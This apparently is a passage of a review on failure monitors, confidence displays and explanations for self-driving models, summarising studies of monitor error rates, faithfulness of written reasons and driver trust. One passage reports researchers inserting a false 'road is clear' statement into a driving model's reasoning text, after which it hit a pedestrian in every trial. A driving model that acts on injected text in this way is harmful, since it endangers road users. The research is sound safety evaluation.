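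The group's follow-up, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), added camera images and predicted failures seven seconds ahead with more than 85% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the test contained equal numbers of failures and successes, these figures imply that the method missed about 10% of failures. Seven seconds is more than three times the 2.2 seconds the driver had in the stopped-car example. A third paper by the group, *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used data from more than 2,600 disengagements to predict them from the car's planned paths. This method worked slightly better than earlier ones that used similarly simple data.

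The camera part of the 2022 system mainly recognized generally difficult situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds before a failure. The part that used the car's state recognized sudden braking or swerving just before the failure. So the early warning may often have been about something the driver could already see, and the more specific warning came late. The network also learned to predict needless takeovers by cautious drivers.

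TUM's account of the project, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, describes about 2,500 driver interventions. The 2022 paper used 14 hours of driving. If both figures describe the same data, drivers intervened every 20 seconds on average, far more often than a car owner would accept. The recordings must have contained many more failures than ordinary driving does. That is sensible for training a predictor, but misleading as a guide to how it would perform in a private car.

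### End-to-end planners in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests use planners closer to those in modern cars and often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

Advani and colleagues tested monitors on VAD, an end-to-end planner that plans three seconds ahead, using 5,119 recorded moments from nuScenes. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than 2 metres on average from what the human driver did or would have caused a collision that the human avoided. Measures of how unfamiliar the scene was to the network predicted failure about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53. Monitors trained on past failures scored up to 0.90.

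When Advani and colleagues set aside the 20% of moments with the highest predicted risk, the failure rate among the rest fell from 31.4% to 17.1%. The monitor therefore caught about 57% of failures and flagged about 3% of good plans. Its false-alarm rate was far lower than in the BMW tests, but it missed many more failures.

The results were worse for the failures a driver would most want to know about. For plans that passed within a metre of another road user, the AUROC was only about 0.70. For plans that ended pointing in the wrong direction, it was 0.92 overall but close to chance within sharp curves, where most such errors happened. The monitor had mostly learned that turning is harder than driving straight. Drivers already know this, and it doesn't help them judge whether the car will get a particular bend wrong.

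*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor trained to predict collisions along the planned path and tested on nuScenes with four planners. When the alarm threshold was set to catch half the collisions, 47% to 63% of alarms were correct, depending on the planner. The monitor ranked risky plans significantly better than deep ensembles did for all four planners. The collisions were hypothetical, because the car in the recording followed the human driver's path rather than the planner's.

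They also let a planner drive in a simulator designed to produce dangerous encounters with vehicles that were stationary, approaching from the side or coming head-on. When the monitor caught half the collisions, 95% of its alarms were correct.

Trained monitors have therefore predicted failures better than general measures of uncertainty in most of these comparisons, probably because, as Xiong and colleagues note, an unusual input may be harmless and a familiar one dangerous. The main exception is the test in Grewal and colleagues' simulator. But trained monitors can also miss new kinds of failure, which may be the ones that most need a warning. TUM acknowledges that the BMW system can recognize only situations that the cars have met before.

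### Armchairs, yoga mats and tree trunks

Some researchers look for unfamiliar objects instead of unfamiliar scenes, which is more useful if the problem is something lying in the road. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a method that picked out armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats in lidar data. Unlike two earlier methods, it did not mistake tree trunks in forests for unfamiliar objects, an error that would give drivers on forest roads frequent false warnings.

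Benchmarks for this task usually fix one error rate and measure the other. *ALOOD* (2026), for example, treats nine rare classes of object in nuScenes as unfamiliar. It sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar objects, then measures how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. A system that couldn't tell them apart would accept 95% of the unfamiliar objects too. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that learn by trial and error, not cars, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies and measures the share of normal cases that trigger false alarms. It also gives a score of about 0.95 for a useless detector.

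A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar objects wrongly flags the other 5%. If these errors were independent, a street with 30 familiar objects would produce at least one false alarm in 79% of frames (1 − 0.95³⁰). Even a correctly flagged object may need no response, such as an unfamiliar yoga mat on the pavement. These tests also don't measure how many seconds of warning a driver would get, because they score single objects without following the drive to see whether anything goes wrong.

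### A thousand false alarms for each failure

Failures are much more common in the tests so far than in ordinary driving. At an assumed rate of one dangerous failure per 100,000 ten-second intervals, a car would have one about every 278 hours of driving. The detector in the earlier example of false alarms catches 95% of failures and goes off in 1% of harmless intervals, which makes it better than nearly all the monitors described above.

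Over those 278 hours, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms (99,999 × 0.01) and has a 95% chance of catching the one real failure. An hour contains 360 intervals, so the driver gets 3.6 false alarms an hour. Someone who drives for an hour a day would hear about 1,000 of them over nine months for each real failure. The probability that any particular alarm is real is

(0.00001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1%

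A driver who ignored every alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. The detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in 100,000, for there to be only one false alarm for each failure caught.

We can put the published error rates on the same scale by assuming that each monitor makes one decision every ten seconds. This assumption favors the monitors, since most check several times a second.

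| Test | Warning time | Failures missed | False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelmore and colleagues, 2018 (simulator) | 3 seconds | 27% | 28% | 101 |
| *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (BMW test cars) | 7 seconds | about 10% | 20% | 72 |
| Advani and colleagues (recorded drives) | up to 3 seconds | 43% | 3.3% | 12 |
| Xiong and colleagues (simulator) | within the planned path | 50% | 2.7% | 10 |
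| Grewal and colleagues (simulator, ensembles) | several seconds | a minority | none seen | none seen |

The 10% in the second row is based on assuming equal numbers of failures and successes. The rates for Advani and Xiong follow from their published results. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because failure means something different in each test.

The share of a monitor's alarms that are correct depends on how common collisions are. In Xiong and colleagues' simulator, about half of the samples led to a collision, and 95% of alarms were correct. If one sample in 1,000 led to a collision, only about 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

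Few studies measure false alarms during uneventful driving, but *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) does. It tests a monitor meant to anticipate conflicts between the car's plans and other people's intentions. An early version went off 1.5 times a minute in scenes without any conflict. Letting the monitor abstain in some cases reduced this to 0.34 times a minute, or about 20 an hour. However, the test lasted less than six minutes and the final version went off only twice, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 74 an hour.

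To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000, an engineer would need about 300,000 harmless intervals in a row without a false alarm, or 833 hours of driving. The BMW paper had 14 hours, so Grewal and colleagues' perfect record is compatible with a rate that would be intolerable on the road.

The detector would raise fewer false alarms per failure if it were used only where failures are common. If one in every 1,000 intervals in roadworks contained a failure, the 95% detector would raise about ten false alarms for each failure. That might be tolerable for a short stretch, though the alarms would be warning drivers about roadworks as much as about the car.

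### Moving the threshold

An engineer can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more failures. An idealized monitor can illustrate how steep this tradeoff is. Its scores form a bell curve for harmless intervals and an identical curve, two standard deviations higher, for failures. Its AUROC is 0.92, about as good as Advani and colleagues' best results.

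| Failures caught | Failures missed | False-alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 36% | 130 an hour |
| 80% | 20% | 12% | 44 an hour |
| 50% | 50% | 2.3% | 8 an hour |
| 10% | 90% | 0.05% | one every 5 hours |

The last row shows the only setting a driver might tolerate, and at that setting the monitor misses nine out of ten failures. With one failure every 278 hours, it would still raise about 500 false alarms for each failure it caught. Although an AUROC of 0.92 would be considered high in a paper, fixing this would require a better signal rather than a different threshold.

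The right threshold also depends on what happens after an alarm. In Michelmore and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the car slowed down if the versions of its steering network disagreed a lot. If less than 70% of them supported the chosen steering angle, it slowed down and alerted the operator, and below 60% it braked and asked the operator to take control. Raising these percentages would make the car safer but interrupt the operator more often.

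### Cheaper responses to an alarm

A false alarm distracts the driver and may reduce their trust in the system, which the experiments on displays examine. A false alarm sent to the car's planner does very little harm. Suppose the car responds to each alarm by easing from 60 to 50 mph for the distance it would have covered in ten seconds, which adds two seconds to the trip. At 3.6 false alarms an hour, the delay is about 7 seconds an hour, and even the BMW system's 72 would add less than two and a half minutes. When an alarm is real, the lower speed cuts the car's braking distance from about 60 metres to 42 (at 6 m/s²). The car has to slow gently, because braking hard for no visible reason endangers the car behind.

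Simulations support using a model's confidence to warn of failure. In Michelmore and colleagues' 2019 test, a car approaching an obstacle in unfamiliar conditions got through safely about 90% of the time with the warning system and never without it. In the conditions it had trained on, the car was safe anyway and never stopped to ask for help. Xiong and colleagues had the car brake to a standstill whenever predicted collision risk was high, which cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. Nearly every scenario in their test gave the car a reason to brake, so the results can't show how often it would stop unnecessarily on an ordinary commute.

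Having the planner use perception's uncertainty also addresses failures that no single component causes. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) examined simulated failures of openpilot, a driver-assistance system with public code. Many of them, especially in sunlight, arose where perception handed over to planning. Perception was highly uncertain about lane boundaries and vehicles ahead in direct sunlight or heavy rain, and a planner could have used that uncertainty.

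Engineers can tolerate even more false alarms than a planner can, because they have time to check them. If they checked randomly chosen intervals of ordinary driving, they would find one failure in every 100,000. Checking only the intervals flagged by the 95% detector would raise that rate 95-fold, to about one in 1,050. They can then add the failures to the training data, or collect more data in the same conditions. One of Michelmore and colleagues' networks negotiated a roundabout safely 87% of the time in dry weather, but only 58% when the tests included rain. The researchers suggest using such results to decide what to record next, which in this case would clearly be driving in rain.

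Driver takeovers can serve the same purpose once engineers remove those that don't reflect a failure. *DRARL* (2025) does this by checking whether other road users behaved in a way the driving model would have found very unlikely. It correctly identified 92.5% of 2,400 frames from casual disengagements, in which the driver had simply chosen to take over. When a takeover has a real cause, such as a pedestrian who seemed about to yield and then sped up, the method uses that cause to retrain the driving policy.

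## Whether explanations help people predict a driving model's errors

A driver who knows why the car braked unnecessarily may be able to predict where it will do so again. Confidence scores don't show why the car acted as it did, so researchers have tried showing people heat maps of the camera image, the network's intermediate results, and reasons in words. An explanation can help only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what caused the car's action, and even a faithful explanation may not help people predict the next error.

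### Heat maps

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In 2017, McAllister and colleagues mentioned research in which driving decisions depended most on the edges of other cars and the lane markings immediately ahead. That is reassuring, since people look at the same things, but the group thought the methods needed much more work before anyone used them in real cars.

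Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built the attention map into the network itself. Their network steers using a single front camera. It divides the image into a grid of 200 cells, gives each cell a weight so that the weights add up to 1, and multiplies each cell's features by its weight. A cell with a weight near zero can therefore hardly affect the steering. The attention map is a picture of these weights. On one set of recordings, the average steering error was about 2.5 degrees with or without the weighting.

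A large weight doesn't prove that a cell affected the steering, because the network may have to process an area before it can rule it out. For example, trees and bushes get large weights in places where road signs often stand. Kim and Canny therefore grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time, and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. They then removed the blobs that made no real difference from the map, which eliminated 62% of the blobs in one set of recordings and 58% in another.

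The filter may also remove too much. If a network can steer by either of two lane markings, hiding either one alone won't change the steering, so the filter would delete both. A driver also can't learn much from what the map leaves out, because a cyclist without a highlight may be one the network has missed or one it has detected and doesn't need to steer around. Kim and Canny didn't test the maps on drivers.

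*Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024) reports that one model's attention maps were far from readable even when it drove perfectly. The researchers trained the network to focus on vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lane markings, which can make the maps more intuitive. But if training rewards a network for highlighting pedestrians, a highlighted pedestrian is weaker evidence that the network is using that information to drive. Checking whether it is would require a masking test like Kim and Canny's.

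### Paths, lanes and concepts

The most useful thing to show a supervising driver may be the planned path, because it is itself a prediction of what the car will do. A driver who sees the path run through a parked van can tell that something is wrong without knowing why the model chose it. But the path may not extend far enough ahead to give the driver time to respond. At 70 mph, a three-second plan covers 94 metres. In the earlier stopped-car example, the path would reach the obstacle only when the car was 94 metres from it. Since the car needs 82 metres to stop, the driver would have about 0.4 seconds to respond. A six-second plan covers 188 metres and would show the problem as soon as the stopped car came into view.

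A display of detected lanes and vehicles lets the driver compare the car's detections with the road. In a traditional chain of programs, the planner works from these detections, so a vehicle missing from the screen is a real warning. In an end-to-end network, one branch may draw the lanes while the planner relies on something else. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) addresses this by measuring how strongly a driving model responds to each of its intermediate components. In simulated right turns, the model responded most to information about its route. At intersections, its response to traffic lights and stop signs rose significantly. An engineer could use this method to catch a model that detects red lights but barely responds to them.

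Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, went further and made the planner base its choice on what the screen shows. Their planner, from the self-driving company Motional, scores 146 possible paths and picks the best. They inserted a layer that turns the network's internal summary of each path into probabilities for a few readable concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The final score depends only on these probabilities, so the concepts cause the choice. In simulation, the car drove about as well as it did without the layer.

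The names of the concepts are less reliable than their causal role. On held-out data, the layer's average precision was 23%, so most of the concepts it predicted were absent from the scene. A high reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" may mean only that the scene resembles ones in which human drivers stopped.

Kenny and colleagues tried the system in a real car on closed sites, with an experienced safety driver. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display instead showed a peak in "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place with a similar reading, so the cone was not the cause.

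Their tests with a cyclist are the best argument for giving drivers explanations. The car stopped safely every time, but the display's reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began starting the tests at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. The display had exposed a fault that the driver could not have seen from the car's behaviour, the kind of fault that worried Bainbridge. Still, a driver who predicted from the display that the car would hit the cyclist would have been wrong every time, because the display covered only the planner.

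### Reasons in words

Some recent driving models write out a reason before they plan a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a model that takes in video from several cameras, writes a short statement linking its decision to a cause in the scene, and then plans its path for the next six seconds. This took 99 milliseconds in road tests. NVIDIA also rewarded the model in training when its path matched its statement, and reports that this stage made the two 37% more consistent.

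When NVIDIA launched the Alpamayo models in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they would let cars "explain their driving decisions", according to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026). At the time, NVIDIA offered them to train smaller models that would run in the car. It has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, whose written reasoning should help developers check its decisions, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), from November, covers fitting reasoning models into the car's own computer, so drivers may see such reasons before long.

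A driving model may give a reason before it acts without that reason causing the action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce the text and the path from the same visual features, without the path depending on the text. Researchers can test for this by changing the text, keeping the images the same, and seeing whether the path changes.

In simulator tests, *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the text produced by one model, ORION, influenced its driving, but the meaning of the text didn't. ORION's explanations had seemed good, because its stated intention matched its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The researchers then inserted a passage that shortened ORION's planned path by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words of the passage had almost the same effect (0.43 metres), and replacing it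 with the word "depicts", repeated, had nearly twice the effect (0.85 metres).

Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, did respond to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20 metres less than usual. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The model always stopped without the statement, but hit the pedestrian in all four trials with it. The same statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. The researchers conclude that faithful reasons carry a risk, since a model that acts on what it writes can also crash because of it. The simulator's images were unlike those Alpamayo had trained on, which probably made it rely on the text more than it would on a real road.

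Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 recordings of real driving. They rewrote its stated decision, for example from a nudge left to a nudge right, and subtracted the effect of only rewording the original. The rewrite moved the planned path by 0.64 metres on average, about 19% of the change that came from blanking the cameras, which they call a weak link. But the end of the path moved by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane, and that is a large shift on a road. For ORION they found, as Nguyen and colleagues did, that deleting the text had a much larger effect than reversing its meaning.

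In a third test, *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 inserted reasons that called for contradictory manoeuvres, and its path stayed the same. But they tried this on only one scene, and an average like Manalu and colleagues' may well include many scenes in which the text made no difference. The text probably does affect this model's driving, much more in some situations than in others, and a driver reading it could not tell which situation they were in.

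Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models about causes in road scenes, such as whether the car would have kept going if the light had been red. The models' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the accuracy of their planned paths. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a driver shouldn't take a sensible explanation as a sign that the car will drive well.

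Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited reasons with the paths. When a model called AutoVLA named a direction, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5, the two matched in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. The test may understate how well Alpamayo's reasons match its paths, because its statements include small manoeuvres such as nudging round a stopped truck. A car that nudges left can easily end up to the right if it then returns to its lane or the road bends right. Even so, a driver who read "left" would have learned almost nothing about where the car would be at the end of the plan.

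*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training that rewards a planner for faithful reasons as well as accurate paths. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking, while the car drives, whether the reason and the path agree. A mismatch could serve as a warning, but if Alpamayo's mismatches are as common as Manalu and colleagues found, most are probably harmless.

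Drivers also need time to read an explanation. At four words a second, Alpamayo's statement "Nudge left due to the vehicle entering from the right" takes 2.5 seconds to read, longer than the 2.2 seconds available in the stopped-car example.

### Liking, trusting and predicting

An explanation may make people like a car more, trust it more, or predict its behavior better. Only better prediction directly helps a supervisor catch an error. To measure it, researchers have to ask people to predict what the model did before revealing the answer.

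Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested how well people could predict the errors of a model that answers questions about photographs. They hired 280 people online. Each person saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images, and in the main task predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The first 50 images were for practice. Always predicting a correct answer would have scored 58%, and people who got no feedback scored 63%. People who were told after each practice image whether the model had been right scored about 76% on the remaining 50 images, where they got no feedback.

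Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried attention maps, a second kind of heat map, and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers. None of these explanations made a significant difference, whether or not people also got feedback. The bar chart may have contained too little information, since a small network trained to predict failures from the same five numbers scored only 61%. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the heat maps that weren't there.

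The result is also a reason to doubt that explanations would help drivers, who have less time and get far less feedback than the people in this study. But the study used an old model and tested only three kinds of explanation, so a better explanation might still help.

People who can predict a model's output won't necessarily spot its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants could see how it worked while others saw only its answer. Those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its advice no more closely than people given the eight-fact formula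 with its workings hidden, even though following it would have improved their estimates.

The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people who saw it from the odd layout. When they added a note in a later experiment saying that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared.

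Predicting a model's output is more useful in driving than in apartment pricing, provided that the driver is looking at the road. A driver who correctly predicts that the car won't brake for a stopped lorry can see at once that this is a mistake, whereas nobody can see the true price of an apartment. But a detailed explanation on a screen could distract the driver from the road, much as the formula seems to have distracted people from the bathrooms.

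People can also work through only simple models. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, had 1,000 people work out the outputs of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. The first Alpamayo model has about 10 billion parameters, so no driver can work through its calculations, and an explanation has to supply a rule of thumb instead.

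Studies of explanations in driving have mostly not tested whether people can predict a car's errors. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), participants watched 38 short driving clips, ranked different wordings of an explanation, and said which seat they would prefer in a car with or without explanations. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) gave people false reasons for a car's actions and measured comfort, reliance, satisfaction and confidence in its driving. These measures can't show whether anyone would have foreseen a crash. Stated trust is a poor substitute even for measuring behaviour. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people reported more confidence in the simple, visible formula but did not rely on it more.

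Kenny and colleagues came closer to testing whether explanations help. In an online study, they showed 120 people the videos of their car's odd behaviour, along with the safety driver's original, mistaken theory. One group also saw the concept explanations, while the other read only that the car had learned from human experts. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the mistaken theory averaged 3.4 in the first group and 5.5 in the second. The difference is large, but the explanations nearly stated that the theory was wrong. Participants also judged events that had already happened. A stronger test would pause the video before the car reacted, as Ayoub and colleagues did, and ask people with and without the concept display what the car would do next.

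### People with more time

Defenders of interpretability can reply that explanations are better suited to engineers, who have more time than drivers to study them. In the cyclist tests, for example, the car had a perfect record judged by its driving alone, but the near-zero reading gave the team a reason to look further. They found that the perception system had detected the cyclist but the planner lacked suitable inputs for representing one. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may also have contained too few cyclists. Engineers can then fix both problems before the car encounters a cyclist that the backup system can't handle.

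Not every kind of explanation helps engineers. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) discusses a study in which people used saliency maps to look for bugs in image classifiers. In most cases they found the bugs from the model's answers rather than the maps. A program trained to do the same job was right more than 95% of the time when given the answers, but only 50% to 65% of the time when given the maps.

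Crash investigators could gain most from recorded intermediate results. If a car runs a red light, for example, the records may show whether perception or planning was at fault. Written reasons are riskier evidence. When ORION's text mentioned a nearby light that was actually red, it described the light as green nearly half the time, but the text had no meaningful influence on the driving. An investigator who trusted the text could blame the crash on a misread light when something else caused it.

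Investigators can test a theory about why a model chose a path by changing the scene and running the model again. Manalu and colleagues erased the object given as the reason in a model's explanation, along with its shadow and reflections, and checked the edited images by hand. The models' new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but their new paths didn't always match those explanations. The test required editing 1,332 frames for Alpamayo 1.5 alone, which is a reasonable amount of work after a fatal crash.

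## Experiments on showing confidence to drivers

A driver can take in a number or symbol much faster than a sentence, so a confidence display might help when an explanation would come too late. Researchers usually test such displays in driving simulators. One group supervises a car with the display, and another supervises the same car without it. When the car fails, the researchers compare how quickly and safely the two groups take over.

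### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, put 34 people in a simulator at Loughborough University. A Level 3 car drove them along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they worked on a visual search puzzle on a tablet. Visibility in the fog varied between about 1,000 and 90 metres. One group had an animated heart on the dashboard with a number beside it. The heart beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red whenever the rate went up. After 40 seconds of the thickest fog, the car asked everyone to take over, 7 seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. Another car was passing on the right, so drivers couldn't simply swerve.

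Drivers with the display didn't touch the controls significantly sooner (after 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 in the other group), but they took over more safely. Kunze and colleagues measured time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit the obstacle if nothing changed. Its lowest value averaged 2.8 seconds with the heart and 1.6 without, a gain of 1.1 seconds before rounding. With so few participants, the published statistics are compatible with a true gain of 0.1 to 2.1 seconds. Drivers with the heart also steered less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s² instead of 2.5.

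The drivers who saw the heart were probably better prepared because they had been watching the road. In the thick fog, the share of time they spent looking at the road was 22 percentage points higher than in the clear stretch just before it, and the share they spent looking at the puzzle fell by about as much. The other group's attention didn't change significantly, although they could see the same fog. When the researchers froze the simulation halfway through, blanked the screens and asked about the surrounding traffic, the group with the heart gave more correct answers.

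The display also had drawbacks. Before the takeover request, people spent 12% of their viewing time on it. They reported significantly more effort and disliked having to keep checking for changes. They also solved fewer puzzles than the other group, even when the heart on the screen was beating at its slowest. Their other workload ratings, including frustration, were no worse, and their own heart rates didn't follow the one on the screen.

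### Safer responses, but no pattern in trust

Several other experiments found that a confidence display improved responses to a failure. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in simulated snow. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, describes their display as a stack of seven boxes that emptied as visibility got worse, with a red marker at the level where the car might no longer cope. Drivers who had the display took over significantly faster when they had to. They also did more of their other task and trusted the car less.

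Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, instead showed drivers a cartoon face with a questioning look 3 seconds before an uncertain situation. Every driver experienced both a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. According to Hopkins, the face increased the minimum time to collision by 1.1 seconds on average. Drivers who saw it were also more aware of the situation and of the car's fallibility. In a 2015 experiment by Stockert, Richardson and Lienkamp, a bar that went from green through yellow to red led drivers to brake 4 seconds sooner on average when adaptive cruise control failed.

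| Experiment | Response to failure | Attention to other tasks | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helldin and colleagues | Faster takeover | More | Lower |
| Beller and colleagues | 1.1 seconds more margin | Less | Higher |
| Stockert and colleagues | Braking 4 seconds sooner | Less | Higher |
| Kunze and colleagues | 1.1 seconds more margin, but no faster | Less | Depended on the fog |

All four displays helped drivers when the car failed, but trust rose in two experiments and fell in another. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether a display works. It is an even worse measure of trust calibration, since a display that raised trust equally in fog and sunshine would make drivers rely more on the car even when it was about to fail.

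A better test is whether trust goes up and down with the car's ability. Kunze and colleagues came close to this by asking people repeatedly during the drive to rate their trust in the car as a percentage. The ratings fell as the fog thickened when the heart was shown, but didn't vary with the fog when it wasn't. Lee and See call this good resolution, provided that the car was less reliable in fog. But the car failed only once, at the very end, so until then people had seen it drive equally well in all conditions. Their trust was following the number on the dashboard, and might have followed a wrong number just as closely.

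Better trust calibration does not necessarily make driving safer. In a thesis at the University of Waterloo, Dikmen tested augmented-reality cues that showed what the car could sense. Drivers calibrated their trust better with the cues and liked having them, but the cues had no major safety benefits.

### Three days of real mistakes

In most of these experiments, researchers decided in advance what the display would show. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) instead used the output of real neural networks, including their mistakes, in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*. They filmed drives through the German city of Ulm and ran the recordings through one network that coloured in vehicles, people and signs, and another that predicted whether each pedestrian would cross. Fifty Americans watched the resulting videos online, in a morning and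 an evening session on each of three days. The researchers presented the videos as rides in a fully automated car.

Trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety also rose, from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. Mental workload and awareness of the situation didn't change significantly over the three days. Half the participants left comments, and ten of those 25 complained about errors in the display. One saw the software mark a statue as a person. Another noticed that it missed several people at a bus stop and detected a man on a moped only when he was almost out of sight.

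Jansen and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure to such displays can build trust and may give people more realistic expectations. The claim about trust is plausible, but no group watched the same rides without the overlays, so six smooth rides alone might have raised trust. Jansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Peintner and colleagues that did include a comparison without any display. In that experiment, bars and percentages showing uncertainty lowered trust.

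The evidence for more realistic expectations is weaker. The same networks produced the overlays on all three days, so the software was no more trustworthy on the third day than on the first. The software also played no part in the driving, because the researchers added the overlays to the recordings afterwards. The viewers never had to take over, so the study can't show whether anyone would have used the overlays to anticipate an error.

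### A display that gives the failure away

The most serious weakness of the simulator experiments is that the confidence signal was usually based on more information about upcoming failures than a real car would have. Hopkins openly acknowledges this weakness in her own experiment, which tested 36 drivers aged 25 to 30 who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Each took four drives, two with a display and two without, and the car failed twice in every drive. Some failures had a visible cause, such as an intersection where the car would follow the edge line into a turning lane instead of going straight. Others happened without any cue outside the car.

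Nineteen drivers got an ordinary takeover request 6 seconds before each failure. The other 17 had a version of Helldin and colleagues' boxes, which dropped to level 5 at 26 seconds before the failure, level 4 at 20 seconds, level 3 at 14 seconds and level 2 at 6 seconds, with a beep. Both displays led to better takeovers than no display. When the failure had a visible cause, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the boxes than with the request.

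But as Hopkins points out, every drop in the boxes was followed by a failure, so the boxes only gave drivers more time to prepare. A countdown clock would have given them the same information. She recommends that future experiments let the level rise and fall throughout the drive. Her result is still useful as an upper limit, because it shows roughly what a driver could do with a monitor that had no false alarms or missed failures. No monitor tested so far has been shown to perform that well on the road.

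The other experiments have this problem to different degrees. Kunze and colleagues made the heart rate depend entirely on visibility, placed their only failure in the thickest fog, and had everyone meet the fog in the same order. Beller and colleagues tested their face display under harder conditions, because only some of the situations it signalled required the driver to act. It still improved safety, so a confidence display can evidently help despite some false alarms. How many false alarms it can have and still help matters a great deal, because only about one alarm in 1,000 was real in the earlier example of a detector on ordinary roads.

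### Crying wolf

Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016), in *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, varied how often notices of reduced confidence were right. Their 34 volunteers took a 32-minute motorway drive in a moving simulator, with 16 places where the car might lose track of its lane. Each notice was a request for extra vigilance, not for a takeover. Some drivers got notices only before real failures, while others also got many that no failure followed. The researchers also varied whether the driver could see why the car was drifting, and whether it drifted towards a busy lane or a wide shoulder.

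When the notices were often wrong and the cause of the drift was hard to see, drivers were least likely to take over before the drift began, and some also responded later. Fewer responses were late when the notices were always right. Tijerina and colleagues discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect. It appeared under the conditions in which a confidence display ought to be most useful, since a driver who can see the cause of the trouble needs a warning less.

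With three factors and 34 people, each combination had only about four drivers, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Drivers rated the notices useful and acceptable regardless of how often the notices were wrong, so a carmaker that relied on customer satisfaction might never find out that drivers had begun to ignore the display.

In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts also compared accurate and inaccurate confidence displays, in a simulator with 20 drivers. Drivers made more correct takeover decisions and trusted the car more when the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability. This supports using accurate displays and keeping inaccurate ones out of cars. However, the rate of correct decisions counts needless and missed takeovers equally, and missed ones are usually far more dangerous.

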